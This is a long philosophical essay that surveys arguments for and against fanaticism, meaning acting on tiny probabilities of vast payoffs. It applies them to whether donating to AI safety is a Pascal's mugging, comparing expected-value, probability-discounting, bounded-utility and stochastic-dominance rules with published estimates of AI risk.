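Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness unpalatable too. A reckless person can construct a version of the St Petersburg game whose prizes grow so fast that she values the game more than any prize she could win. However much she won, she would trade her winnings for another identical game, even though she has no reason to think it is better than the one she just played.

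Recklessness also leads to Pascal's original wager. A reckless person prefers a one in a trillion chance of some enormously long happy life to a hundred happy years for certain. An infinite happy life would be even better, so she must also prefer a one in a trillion chance of that to the hundred years. The same reasoning works for any other probability and finite number of years. Someone who pays Pascal's mugger on principle therefore can't reject the wager just because it involves an infinite good.

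Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that nobody can create infinite value. They could build a utopia, but if they care about infinite value in this way, they will probably spend nearly everything on research that never succeeds. For people today, the advice might hardly change, because a flourishing civilisation would also be well placed to find infinite value if it exists. But the reasons for the advice would change. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live until somebody discovers how to give you infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

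Being timid may not protect anyone from these problems. Suppose you are almost sure that value has an upper limit but give some credence to utilitarianism, on which it has none. If you handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and you prefer an option whenever one of your theories favours it and none opposes it, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that your preferences are a weighted sum of the theories' valuations. Utilitarianism's part of that sum has no upper limit, so the whole sum has none, and you are reckless. You can avoid this by following only the theory you find most credible, as some philosophers recommend. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their argument could be a reason to do so.

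### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues that we should accept the reckless conclusion. In his opening case, you have $2,000 to give to charity. If you spend it on bednets, you will certainly prevent one death. You could instead fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested might support minds in the far future. There is a tiny chance, perhaps one in 10¹⁰⁰, that your money would make the research succeed and lead to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the bednets, but he argues that funding the research is better, even if the number of lives is finite, as long as it is large enough.

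He distrusts the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are clear mistakes, but they don't show that ignoring a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance is a mistake too. The devil's deals also depend on intuitions about numbers nobody can imagine. If we shouldn't trust our reluctance to take the last ticket, it is hard to see why we should trust our feeling that 10⁶⁹³ happy years are so much better than 10⁶⁹².

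Wilkinson also considers an objection from the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argued that people live only once and face too few choices for long shots to be worthwhile. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason for caution with your own life, but that countless people make moral choices, so enough of their long shots will succeed to make the bets worthwhile overall. This reply works if the bets are independent, as they are when many charities each fund a different unlikely cure. But donors to AI safety are all betting on the same event. If a million of them each give $10,000, then on Greaves and MacAskill's figures they together lower the risk by one in 10,000, and the outcome will most likely be the same as if they had given nothing.

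Wilkinson's first positive argument is a version of the devil's deals in which the prizes are lives saved. It relies on a premise he calls Minimal Trade-Offs, that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some fixed, slight proportional drop in probability. A critic can deny this premise, and Wilkinson concedes that giving it up might seem a small sacrifice.

Wilkinson gives an argument about scale. Suppose a critic says that no prize is large enough to make a one-in-a-million chance of winning it better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. The critic accepts, however, that a large enough prize would make the gamble better than saving one life for certain. Now suppose that both the prize and the number of lives saved for certain are 1,000 times larger. The critic no longer prefers the gamble. Wilkinson thinks this is inconsistent, since the two choices have the same structure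 and each extra life is worth as much as the last.

If the critic says the gamble is never better than even the smallest sure benefit, they avoid this problem but face another. Somewhere between one in a million and certainty, there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that no number of lives saved at the lower probability is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

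Most critics would do better to reject the premise about scale. Wilkinson assumes that value is the total welfare in the world and has no limit, though he thinks similar arguments work for other views. A critic who believes that value has a limit will expect scale to matter. Another might share his view of value but say that 1,000 certain deaths are too many to accept at such odds, while one is not. This position isn't obviously irrational, but she would have to explain why the cutoff falls where it does.

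### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's strongest arguments start from the idea that events in ancient Egypt should not affect which charity is best today, since nothing we do can change them. One version of this principle, which he calls Background Independence, is that adding the same amount of value to every outcome of both options never changes which option is better. People who think value has an upper limit have to reject it. If the ancient Egyptians flourished, the world is already closer to the limit and a vast future adds less, so a donor might need to learn about ancient Egypt before choosing between bednets and AI safety.

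A critic of fanaticism who accepts Background Independence still has a problem if she is uncertain about the past. She may think that a one in a million chance of saving a vast number of people is no better than saving one life for certain. She can also compare the two options by how likely each is to bring the total value of the world, including its unknown past, up to any given level.

The sure option brings the world up to that level only if the rest of the world falls short by one life or less. The gamble, if it pays off, makes up almost any shortfall. Suppose her uncertainty about the past spreads over millions of lives, with a substantial chance of extremes in both directions. A shortfall of one life or less is then so unlikely that the gamble is more likely to bring the world up to the level, whichever level she picks. This would not hold if her uncertainty followed a bell curve, because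 if the world fell short of a level far below the centre, it would probably fall short by only a little.

Stochastic dominance is the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Hardly any decision theorist rejects it. So the critic has to prefer the gamble while she is unsure about the past, even though she would not if she knew exactly what had happened.

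Wilkinson extends the argument with the Bronze Age civilisation of the Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less. The critic could spend years digging to learn how well its people had lived. She can predict that, whatever she finds, she will conclude that the gamble is no better than saving one life, yet she must prefer the gamble until she has done the digging. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

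The argument requires very wide uncertainty. Wilkinson accepts that people may know too much about ancient Egypt to be that uncertain about it, but they are less likely to know that much about the rest of the universe. He cites work by Tarsney suggesting that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to favour many such gambles when the chance of success is at least one in a billion, and probably when it is much lower. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a gift of $100,000 to AI safety has a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

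### Russell's contradictions

Russell argues that the principles behind the arguments about distant galaxies and the Indus Valley raise as many problems for fanatics as for their critics. The general principle that would support the argument about galaxies is separability: if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when you add the same uncertain events elsewhere to both.

Russell's counterexample uses a lottery, W, that works like the St Petersburg game but creates happy lives instead of paying money. It creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on, and *w* is the number created. A separate bonus coin, which does not affect W, helps determine the results of two other lotteries, X and Y.

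| | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | *w* | *w* |
| X | 1 | 2*w* − 1 |
| Y | 2*w* − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2*w* | 2*w* |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on. At each of these probabilities it creates one life fewer than W, so W is better. W is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, running W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than running X here and Y there. But both arrangements always create 2*w* lives. If only the number of happy lives matters, separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true, and Russell thinks we should keep dominance.

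Beckstead and Thomas can limit separability to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, where it is consistent with dominance and still leads to fanaticism. Russell accepts this but asks why anyone should believe the restricted principle. He argues that if distant events are irrelevant because we can't affect them, that should hold for every gamble, and we now know it doesn't. He also shows that separability could hold for all gambles if each galaxy's value had its own upper limit, so that improvements far away could not always make up for losses nearby. In his model of that view, fanaticism is false.

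A worse problem for the Indus Valley argument is that fanatics also violate the principle it relies on. The principle is that if one option would not be better than another whatever you learned, it is not better before you learn it. Fanatics have to accept that some St Petersburg games are better than any prize the games could give. Suppose a fanatic can choose between two such games. The second has slightly larger prizes, but each of those prizes is still worth less than playing the first game. She prefers the second game, but once she learns what finite prize it gave, she would rather play the first. She can predict this in advance, just as Wilkinson's critic can predict her own conclusion about the Indus Valley.

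Russell says he doesn't know whether fanaticism is false, and that every consistent view he found is very strange. His counterexamples built on the St Petersburg game involve infinitely many possible outcomes, so a fanatic could hope to dismiss them as puzzles about infinity. Wilkinson can't easily do this, because his own argument uses an unlimited range of possible pasts, and he has argued elsewhere that the value of humanity's future may behave like the Pasadena game.

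Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, reaches a more limited conclusion. He argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism without giving up one of three plausible claims: that preferences never run in a circle, a minimal dominance principle, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He adds that a positive case for even weak fanaticism requires much more contentious assumptions. He seems right to be cautious, since these arguments make a stronger case that opponents of fanaticism face hard choices than that we should all become fanatics.

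### Greaves and MacAskill's answer

Greaves and MacAskill tentatively defend expected value, relying partly on an earlier version of Beckstead and Thomas's paper. They call research on the alternatives "embryonic" and say that nobody can settle the question yet.

They also argue that society's chances of averting a catastrophe are not tiny. People sensibly take precautions against a one in a million risk of death, which is roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles or driving 500. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is ten times as large.

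The comparison with seat belts helps less than it seems to. A driver wears a seat belt on thousands of journeys, and across a country seat belts save a predictable number of lives each year. Fastening one also takes almost no effort. A billion dollars spent on bednets could save about 250,000 people if the cost per life saved stayed the same at that scale, so a society that spends the money on AI safety instead gives up far more than a driver does for its one in 100,000 chance.

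Greaves and MacAskill have less to say about individual donors. They could not find an everyday decision that people would call reasonable and that depends on odds of one in ten billion. Their closest example was wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, but they doubt that people wear one for that reason. They decide to trust their judgement about what society should do and to distrust intuitions about very low probabilities. A reader who trusts those intuitions could accept their conclusion for governments but reject it for individual donors.

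### From fanaticism to a donation

None of these philosophers denies that the AI argument resembles the mugging. A fanatic who assigns a one in 10¹⁶ chance to the mugger keeping his promise, however large the promise is, should pay him once it is large enough. Beckstead, Thomas and Wilkinson stipulate the probabilities in their examples, so their arguments don't answer a machine learning researcher who calls the AI case a Pascal's mugging because its probabilities lack evidence. Matthews could not use these arguments to work out whether a donation lowers the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻⁶⁶.

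Fanaticism does not settle what to do even when the probability is known. It implies that some prize is large enough to justify betting on a one in ten billion chance, but not that humanity's future is that large. For example, someone might accept the devil's trades but insist on a tenfold larger prize for every 0.1% drop in probability. She is reckless, since she would take all 50,000 trades. But going from certainty to a one in ten billion chance takes about 23,000 trades, so she would require a prize some 10²³⁰⁰⁰ times as large as the sure good.

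Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is only 10²⁴ future people. That is enough for 23 tenfold increases over the two or three lives that $10,000 of bednets would save, so she would give to AI safety only if the gift had about a 98% chance of saving the future. Few people have such extreme preferences, but a critic could demand a much higher chance than expected value requires and still count as a fanatic. A longtermist therefore needs separate arguments for expected value to get from fanaticism to Greaves and MacAskill's ranking of charities. Wilkinson mentions such arguments but deliberately does not rely on them.

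AI safety research may also differ from the gambles in these papers because it could do harm. The devil's ticket and the positronium research either work or do nothing, but safety research might speed up dangerous technology, as Matthews feared. A fanatic doesn't dismiss possibilities for being unlikely, so she has to compare a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe with the chance of causing one. To do that, she needs to know what the research is likely to achieve.

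## Which decision rules ignore tiny chances, and what would they say about AI risk?

A critic who thinks it foolish to bet on a one in ten billion chance needs a rule for when to stop multiplying probabilities by payoffs. The simplest is probability discounting, which treats every probability below some threshold as zero. Monton (2019) defended this rule in *How to avoid maximizing expected utility* as a way to avoid fanaticism, partly by arguing that people live only once. Wilkinson disputed that argument. With a threshold of one in a million, Pascal would ignore the mugger whatever the reward, because he put the odds of the mugger delivering it at one in 10 quadrillion.

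### Where to put the threshold

In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below one in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the next day and doesn't worry about it. Other people ignore only much smaller chances, and no figure is obviously correct.

Wherever the threshold is set, the value of a chance jumps suddenly there. If the threshold is one in a million, a 1.01 in a million chance of saving a billion people is worth 1,010 lives, but a 0.99 in a million chance is worth nothing. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists other odd results. People who follow the rule don't care how small a risk below the threshold is, or whether it threatens one person or a million. They also refuse every bet on an event whose probability is below the threshold, however generous the odds.

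The verdict can also depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. In a lottery with ten million tickets, someone who ignores chances below one in a million and considers the tickets one at a time will conclude that no ticket can win. Similarly, if they split a 10% chance of AI catastrophe this century according to the hour in which the catastrophe begins, each hour's chance is about one in nine million, so they will ignore the whole risk.

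One remedy is to rank all the outcomes from worst to best, cut a fixed amount of probability off each end, and calculate the expected value of what remains. Tarsney describes this method in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Someone still has to decide how much to cut, but if all the catastrophes are about equally bad, they sit together at the bottom of the ranking, so cutting off one in a million leaves almost all of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

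### Kosonen's money pump

Petra Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that people who discount small probabilities can be exploited, wherever they set the threshold. This is because they violate Independence, the principle in standard decision theory that if you prefer one option to another, you should also prefer any given chance of the first to the same chance of the second.

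Suppose a woman ignores chances below one in a million and otherwise maximises her expected winnings. She has a raffle ticket with a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning, and the prize is a 1 in 1,000 chance of £1 billion. Her overall chance of the billion is one in two million, so she considers the ticket worthless. The organiser offers to change the prize to £10,000 for a £1 fee. That would make the ticket worth £5 to her, so she pays.

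If the ticket comes up, he offers to change the prize back for another £1. Her chance of winning £1 billion would now be 1 in 1,000, well above her threshold, with an expected value of £1 million. She pays again and ends up with her original prize but £2 poorer. If the ticket doesn't come up, she is still £1 poorer than if she had never traded.

Someone who saw the second offer coming might refuse the first, but the organiser can exploit her foresight too. Suppose the prize is £10,000 from the start, and she knows that if she wins, he will offer to exchange it for the chance of a billion. She can predict that she will accept, so she now considers the ticket worthless. She would therefore pay him £1 to promise not to make the offer, even though she could keep the £10,000 for free by saying no. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* defines such arguments as ones in which an agent pays for something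 she could have kept for free, although she knew in advance what choices she would face.

She could resolve to refuse the exchange and stick to that plan, but she would then have to turn down an offer that her own rule recommends. Kosonen considers various ways to avoid this problem and concludes that the money pump makes discounting less plausible. The woman's decision depends on whether she judges a series of chances together or one at a time. Donors who each pay for a small part of a large project face the same problem, even if, as a defender might reply, nobody runs raffles like this.

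### Putting a ceiling on value

Bounded utility leaves the probabilities alone but puts a ceiling on how much value any outcome can have. Suppose Pascal thinks that no number of extra happy days could be worth more than a trillion ordinary ones. At odds of one in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's promise is worth at most a ten-thousandth of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory. A ceiling on value meets this challenge without giving up the theory. Tarsney (2018) explains in *Exceeding Expectations* that the standard axioms require only that people maximise the expectation of some quantity that rises with the number of lives saved. This quantity can rise more and more slowly, so people need not maximise the expected number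 itself. But the axioms also allow a person to save one life for certain rather than take a 50% chance of saving ten.

A ceiling on total value has strange consequences if the universe already contains a great deal of value. On one such curve, *N* happy lives have a total value of *C* × *N*/(*N* + *C*), where *C* is the ceiling. Let *C* be ten trillion. If the only happy lives so far were those of the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived, one more would count for 98% of what it would without a ceiling. If 10²⁰ happy beings also lived in distant galaxies, one more would count for only about a hundred-trillionth. Saving a child from malaria would then hardly matter, because of distant lives that neither the child nor the donor will ever know about.

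The distant beings also affect how charities compare, and whether they raise or lower the relative value of AI safety depends on the shape of the curve. In Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $10,000 gift to AI safety has a one in ten billion chance of saving a future of 10²⁴ people, while the same sum spent on bednets saves 2.5 lives. On the curve above, the AI gift is worth about 400 times as much as the bednets if humanity is alone. If the distant beings exist, both gifts are worth less, but the value of the bednets falls by a far larger factor, so the AI gift is worth about four billion times as much.

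Suppose instead that every life counts in full until the total reaches the ceiling, after which extra lives count for nothing. If the distant beings bring the total almost to the ceiling, a vast human future can add very little, and giving to bednets is better. Wilkinson's donor, who might have to learn about ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, would therefore also have to estimate how many distant beings there are and decide how the value of extra lives changes as the total grows.

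### Tarsney's use of stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney tried to keep ordinary expected value reasoning while allowing people to refuse the most extreme gambles. He relied only on stochastic dominance, the principle that Wilkinson used against critics of fanaticism. Tarsney illustrated the principle with one ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another that pays $2 if it lands tails.

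| Chance of winning at least | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100% |
| $1 | 50% | 50% |
| $2 | 0% | 50% |

The tails ticket dominates because it is never less likely to pay at least a given sum and is more likely to pay at least $2, even though it pays nothing when the coin lands heads. Tarsney's rule lets you choose any option that no alternative dominates. By itself, this rules out very little. You could choose a 51% chance of saving 10 people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first is slightly more likely to save somebody.

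The rule becomes much stricter for people who care about the total value in the world and don't know how much there already is. Suppose you can either do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or lose one. For any level of total value, the gamble can raise the world to that level if the total would otherwise fall short by up to two lives, or lower the world below it if the total would otherwise clear it by less than one life. If you know so little about the total that neighbouring values seem about equally likely, the first situation is about twice as likely as the second. This holds for every level, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

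Like Wilkinson's argument about the past, this one fails if your uncertainty follows a bell curve, but Tarsney thinks nobody should be so confident about extreme totals. We have no evidence that one enormous total is much more likely than the next, and we know of no upper limit on the size of the universe.

Even slight uncertainty has a large effect on ordinary choices. Tarsney imagines someone who is 95% sure that the world's total value lies within a range as wide as the value of 1,000 lives. She considers a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. The gamble has positive expected value if the chance of saving two lives exceeds 25%, and Tarsney's dominance rule requires her to take it if that chance exceeds about 25.2%. If the gamble would save 2,000 people instead, the thresholds are 0.025% and 0.3%. Between the two thresholds, maximizing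 expected value requires her to gamble, but Tarsney's rule allows either choice.

The gap is wider for long shots. Saving one life for certain lifts the world to a given level only if it would otherwise fall short by one life or less. The chance of that is at most about one divided by the width of your uncertainty, which Tarsney measures by the narrowest range with a 50% chance of containing the true total. A long shot can't raise the world's chance of reaching any level by more than its own probability of success, however large the prize. So if your uncertainty spans a billion lives, a long shot needs roughly a one in a billion chance of success before you must choose it over saving one person. Increasing the prize from 10⁵² lives to infinity would hardly lower that threshold.

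This cutoff is less arbitrary than a threshold like Monton's, because it depends on how uncertain you are and on what the safer option would achieve. Dividing up the outcomes doesn't change it. If the odds are around 10⁻³⁰, Tarsney thinks we may well be free to decline the bet.

### Whose chance has to pass the threshold?

The implications of probability discounting for AI depend on whether you apply it to the risk of catastrophe or to the chance that a particular contribution prevents one. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion of safety work has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. With a threshold of one in a million, a government should fund that work, but an individual should not give $10,000, because the chance that so small a gift prevents a catastrophe is below the threshold. With Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, even the government should not fund the work, although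 the danger itself, at one in a thousand, is large enough to count.

Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023) argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism. If existential risk is even one in a thousand, it is above any reasonable threshold for being ignored, although a person who puts it at one in a billion could still say it is too unlikely to count.

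A critic could instead leave out the vast futures that involve space settlement and digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate already excludes them, and AI safety still ranks above bednets.

A single donor's chance of making a difference could still be too small to count. Kosonen proposes treating the donor's gift as part of what many people do together, as we do with votes. If 100,000 people each consider giving $10,000 and each ignores a one in ten billion chance of saving humanity, nobody gives. Together they have passed up a one in 100,000 chance, which each of them would have taken seriously.

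Grouping people in this way still doesn't justify paying the mugger. If a billion people each paid a different mugger, and each promise independently had a one in 10 quadrillion chance of coming true, the chance that any of them came true would be only one in ten million. But Kosonen's answer requires a way to decide who belongs in the group. An AI safety donor could count everybody who gives this year, everybody who will ever give, or only those whose decisions resemble her own, and the combined probability may pass the threshold for one group but not another.

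Bounded utility avoids this difficulty, because making a gift 100,000 times larger multiplies both its chance of success and the number of bednets it could have bought by 100,000. The comparison therefore depends on the ceiling. If humanity's future can be worth at most *C* lives, a $10,000 gift to AI safety is worth at most *C*/10¹⁰ lives, which exceeds the 2.5 lives from bednets when *C* is above 25 billion, only about three times the number of people alive today. A person could set the ceiling lower, but would then have to accept that humanity's whole future matters little more than the present generation.

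Tarsney's rule gives a similar figure. A long shot needs a higher chance of success when the safer option would save more lives, so AI safety spending dominates bednets if our uncertainty about the world's total value spans more than roughly 25 billion lives. Tarsney calls a range of a billion lives a conservative minimum and thinks the true range is much larger. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, his rule would probably require donors to fund AI safety.

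These results all depend on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of how much $1 billion would lower the risk. If the actual reduction is a thousandth of their estimate, both figures rise from 25 billion lives to 25 trillion.

### Tarsney's model of the far future

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney deliberately chose pessimistic figures. He compared spending $1 million on public health programmes, which would save about 333 lives, with spending it on reducing existential risk, for example by funding research on dangerous pathogens.

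He assumed that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving those years by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety implies an effect 500,000 times larger.

Even a successful project may not matter for ever. Another catastrophe could destroy the civilisation it saved. Or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might eventually have taken its place, so that saving humanity would make no difference from then on. Tarsney uses *r* for the expected number of such events per year. If *V*(*t*) is the value that a surviving civilisation produces in year *t*, counting from a thousand years from now, the expected value of the risk reduction is:

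2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × ∫ *V*(*t*) × e^(−*rt*) dt

The term e^(−*rt*) is the chance that no such event has happened by year *t*, so distant years count for less. In one version of the model, humanity stays on Earth and produces as much value each year as it does now. In the other, people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and an average of 300 million people live around each star.

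The table shows how much good the risk reduction does as a multiple of the public health spending.

| Events per year (*r*) | Humanity settles space | Humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If people settle space, the project to reduce existential risk does more good than the health programmes when *r* is below 0.0135% a year. If people stay on Earth, *r* has to be below about one in 80 million, and even if it were zero, the project would do only six times as much good. On a less pessimistic estimate, $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion. If the solar system also eventually supports 100 times as much value as today, the project does more good even without interstellar settlement, as long as *r* is below 0.6% a year.

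Nobody knows which version is right, so Tarsney also averaged over the possibilities. He argued that we should assign a probability of at least one in a thousand to space settlement and, if it happens, at least one in a thousand to *r* being one in a million or lower. On those two assumptions alone, the risk reduction is 47 times better than health spending. Adding a one in a million chance of civilisations that use nearly all of each star's energy to run happy digital minds raises the figure to about 160 billion.

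Nearly all of that 160 billion comes from a scenario with digital civilisations, which has a probability of about one in a trillion. The project has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference, so the chance that it leads to this scenario is around 10⁻²⁶. One reviewer told Tarsney that they might put the chance of such civilisations as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove them from the calculation. Tarsney thought this overconfident but admitted that his own figures were partly subjective.

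He concluded that longtermism survives the objection that we can't predict the far future, if we're willing to rely on minuscule chances. He thought his dominance rule would probably still require reducing existential risk in the same example, but he called such cases borderline. By the rough calculation used above for AI, our uncertainty would have to span about 10¹⁶ lives for the rule to require this. That may be reasonable, because the observable universe has at least 200 billion galaxies and we don't know whether they contain no happy lives or an average of 100,000 each.

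The model fits AI less well than pandemics. It counts a project as successful if the part of the universe we can reach contains an intelligent civilisation, and an AI system that wiped out humanity might build one. To apply the model to AI, one would have to define success as a future worth having instead of survival, and estimate how long a good or bad outcome would last.

### Thorstad's calculation

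The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argued that high estimates of existential risk can weaken the case for reducing it. Suppose each century of human civilisation has value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *q*. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect 1/*q* centuries in total, worth *v*/*q*. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *q*. Its value is therefore *f* × *q* × *v*/*q*, which equals *f* × *v*.

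Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth this century raises the chance of survival by two percentage points and saves an expected five centuries when it works, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century. Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth one century. With 10 billion people in each century, $1 billion of AI safety spending would save an expected 500,000 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of its effect, compared with 250,000 from bednets. AI safety's advantage over bednets would shrink from the factor of 4,000 they calculate to a factor of two.

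Longtermists reply that we may live in a "time of perils", a temporary period in which humanity has powerful technology but has not yet learned to control it. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 more centuries if it survives this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth about 200 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century.

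Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Tarsney, who cites him, calls the hypothesis plausible but highly speculative. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but might offer little protection from engineered diseases or a hostile superintelligence. A century ago, hardly anyone could have imagined the dangers that worry us most today, and future technology may create others.

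But longtermists don't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it stays at 20% per century forever and a 1% chance that it drops to 0.01% per century after this one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last about 105 more, and AI safety spending would do about 42 times as much good as bednets. Most of that advantage comes from the 1% chance, which is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, so probability discounting would not remove it.

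## Are the probabilities in the AI case actually tiny?

The most common reply to the comparison with Pascal is that the chances aren't tiny, so a rule for ignoring tiny chances doesn't apply. People who make this reply cite estimates of 5%, 10% or even 50%, which nobody would round down to zero. But these are usually estimates of p(doom), while the charge of fanaticism concerns the probability that a particular donation or career makes a difference.

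### A team of five

Robert Wiblin used the probability of making a difference when he asked people in 2015 to stop calling AI safety research a Pascal's mugging. He described someone who believes humanity has a 10% chance of creating a superintelligence within 100 years, and a 30% chance of solving the safety problem if people work on it harder and earlier. This person also thinks five suitable researchers, starting now and working on it for the rest of their careers, would raise the chance of solving it by a hundredth of that 30%, or 0.3 percentage points. Wiblin thought this was plausible because five more people would have increased the world's effort at the time by about 20%.

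The team's chance of making the difference is 10% × 0.3% = 0.03%. Each member's share is 0.006%, or about one in 17,000. Wiblin compared this to the chance that one more researcher leads to a cure for malaria. On these figures, the work doesn't need an enormous payoff to look worthwhile. He accepted that the figures might be far too optimistic, or that early work might do harm, but he wanted critics to argue about those points instead of dismissing the subject with a phrase.

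Some commenters replied that the argument they kept hearing was Bostrom's, and that a magazine profile of him had just repeated his calculation about a billionth of a billionth of one per cent. One defender in the discussion called that calculation a fallback to use against people who think safety work will almost certainly fail, and said it was better to argue that the work can succeed. Alexander's calculation about the tornado and the meteorite, also from 2015, supports only the fallback. It makes 10⁻⁶⁶ look absurdly low for a donation's chance of success, but it is not evidence that anyone's chance is as high as one in 17,000.

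### Risks that people already guard against

Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* (2022) replies to people who accept much lower estimates than Wiblin's and worry that they are falling for Pascal's wager. Lewis, who works on existential risk, had heard people call work on a risk Pascalian because they put its probability at only one in 1,000. He answered that a smaller risk makes the work proportionally less valuable, but that people routinely guard against risks a thousand times smaller.

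Lewis's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flying, and he estimated that fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure. Pilots still practise for it in simulators and plan for it before each take-off. Planning for it before any one flight removes only a small part of an already minute risk, yet people admire pilots for being thorough. Lewis put the chance of an asteroid destroying humanity at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, and thought most people were glad that somebody was looking for asteroids. He proposed that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when the chance is one in a million or higher, but left open what to do about a chance of 10⁻⁶⁰.

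Lewis saw that the answer depends on how people group their actions. He estimated that crossing a road once without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who did this every day for 70 years could expect 0.2 serious injuries, which is not small. He therefore suggested that a risk should count if its probability reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of grouping the actions.

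Lewis mentioned one in ten billion as a chance that seems reasonably Pascalian. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply exactly that chance for a $10,000 gift to AI safety. By Lewis's threshold, such a donor therefore avoids the charge only if her gift is counted as part of a larger programme, as Kosonen proposed.

Airlines also have decades of accident records. One commenter on Lewis's post argued that this is the real difference between his examples and a mugging. If astronomers had a well-tested model that gave a new telescope a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, the commenter would take the figure at face value, but a larger figure that somebody made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Another commenter described multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten, to estimate how much a year of their own AI safety research would reduce the risk. The product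 will typically be wrong by a factor of about 170 if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 100,000 if every guess is off by a factor of ten in the same direction.

Lewis preferred to lower the estimate, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then trust the result. The commenter with the telescope example had also cited Karnofsky's adjustment, which shrinks poorly supported estimates in much the same way. Lewis and the commenter disagreed mainly about whether such estimates also need a separate label.

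### What Bengio and Brennan reply

In 2024, Bengio responded to a list of arguments against taking AI safety seriously, including the objection that the case for it is a Pascal's wager. He agreed that if extinction counts as an infinite loss, even the slightest evidence of danger would force us to act. But he thought the comparison fails, mainly because the probabilities aren't tiny. He cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and wrote that 5% is "not Pascal's wager territory". He added that nobody needs to treat the loss as infinite, since AI could do a great deal of finite harm long before it threatened everyone's life. He therefore saw the choice as an ordinary decision under uncertainty.

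Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes a similar argument based on conversations. While writing a magazine article, Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but still worth acting on because septillions of people might live later. Brennan thought people who do reason that way were "very silly", and that critics who dismiss all work on existential risk because of them were equally silly.

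The people Brennan spoke to are an unusual group, as Brennan pointed out. Somebody who concludes from the evidence that AI will soon kill everyone may get a job trying to prevent it, while somebody who concludes that AI will automate programming does something else. People surrounded by colleagues who say 99% can also come to see 50% as moderate. Brennan's own guess was about 1%, which is still roughly the share of people who have red hair. Brennan also observed that engineers working on malaria vaccines or electric aeroplanes would not put the chance of their technology killing everyone on Earth at 1%.

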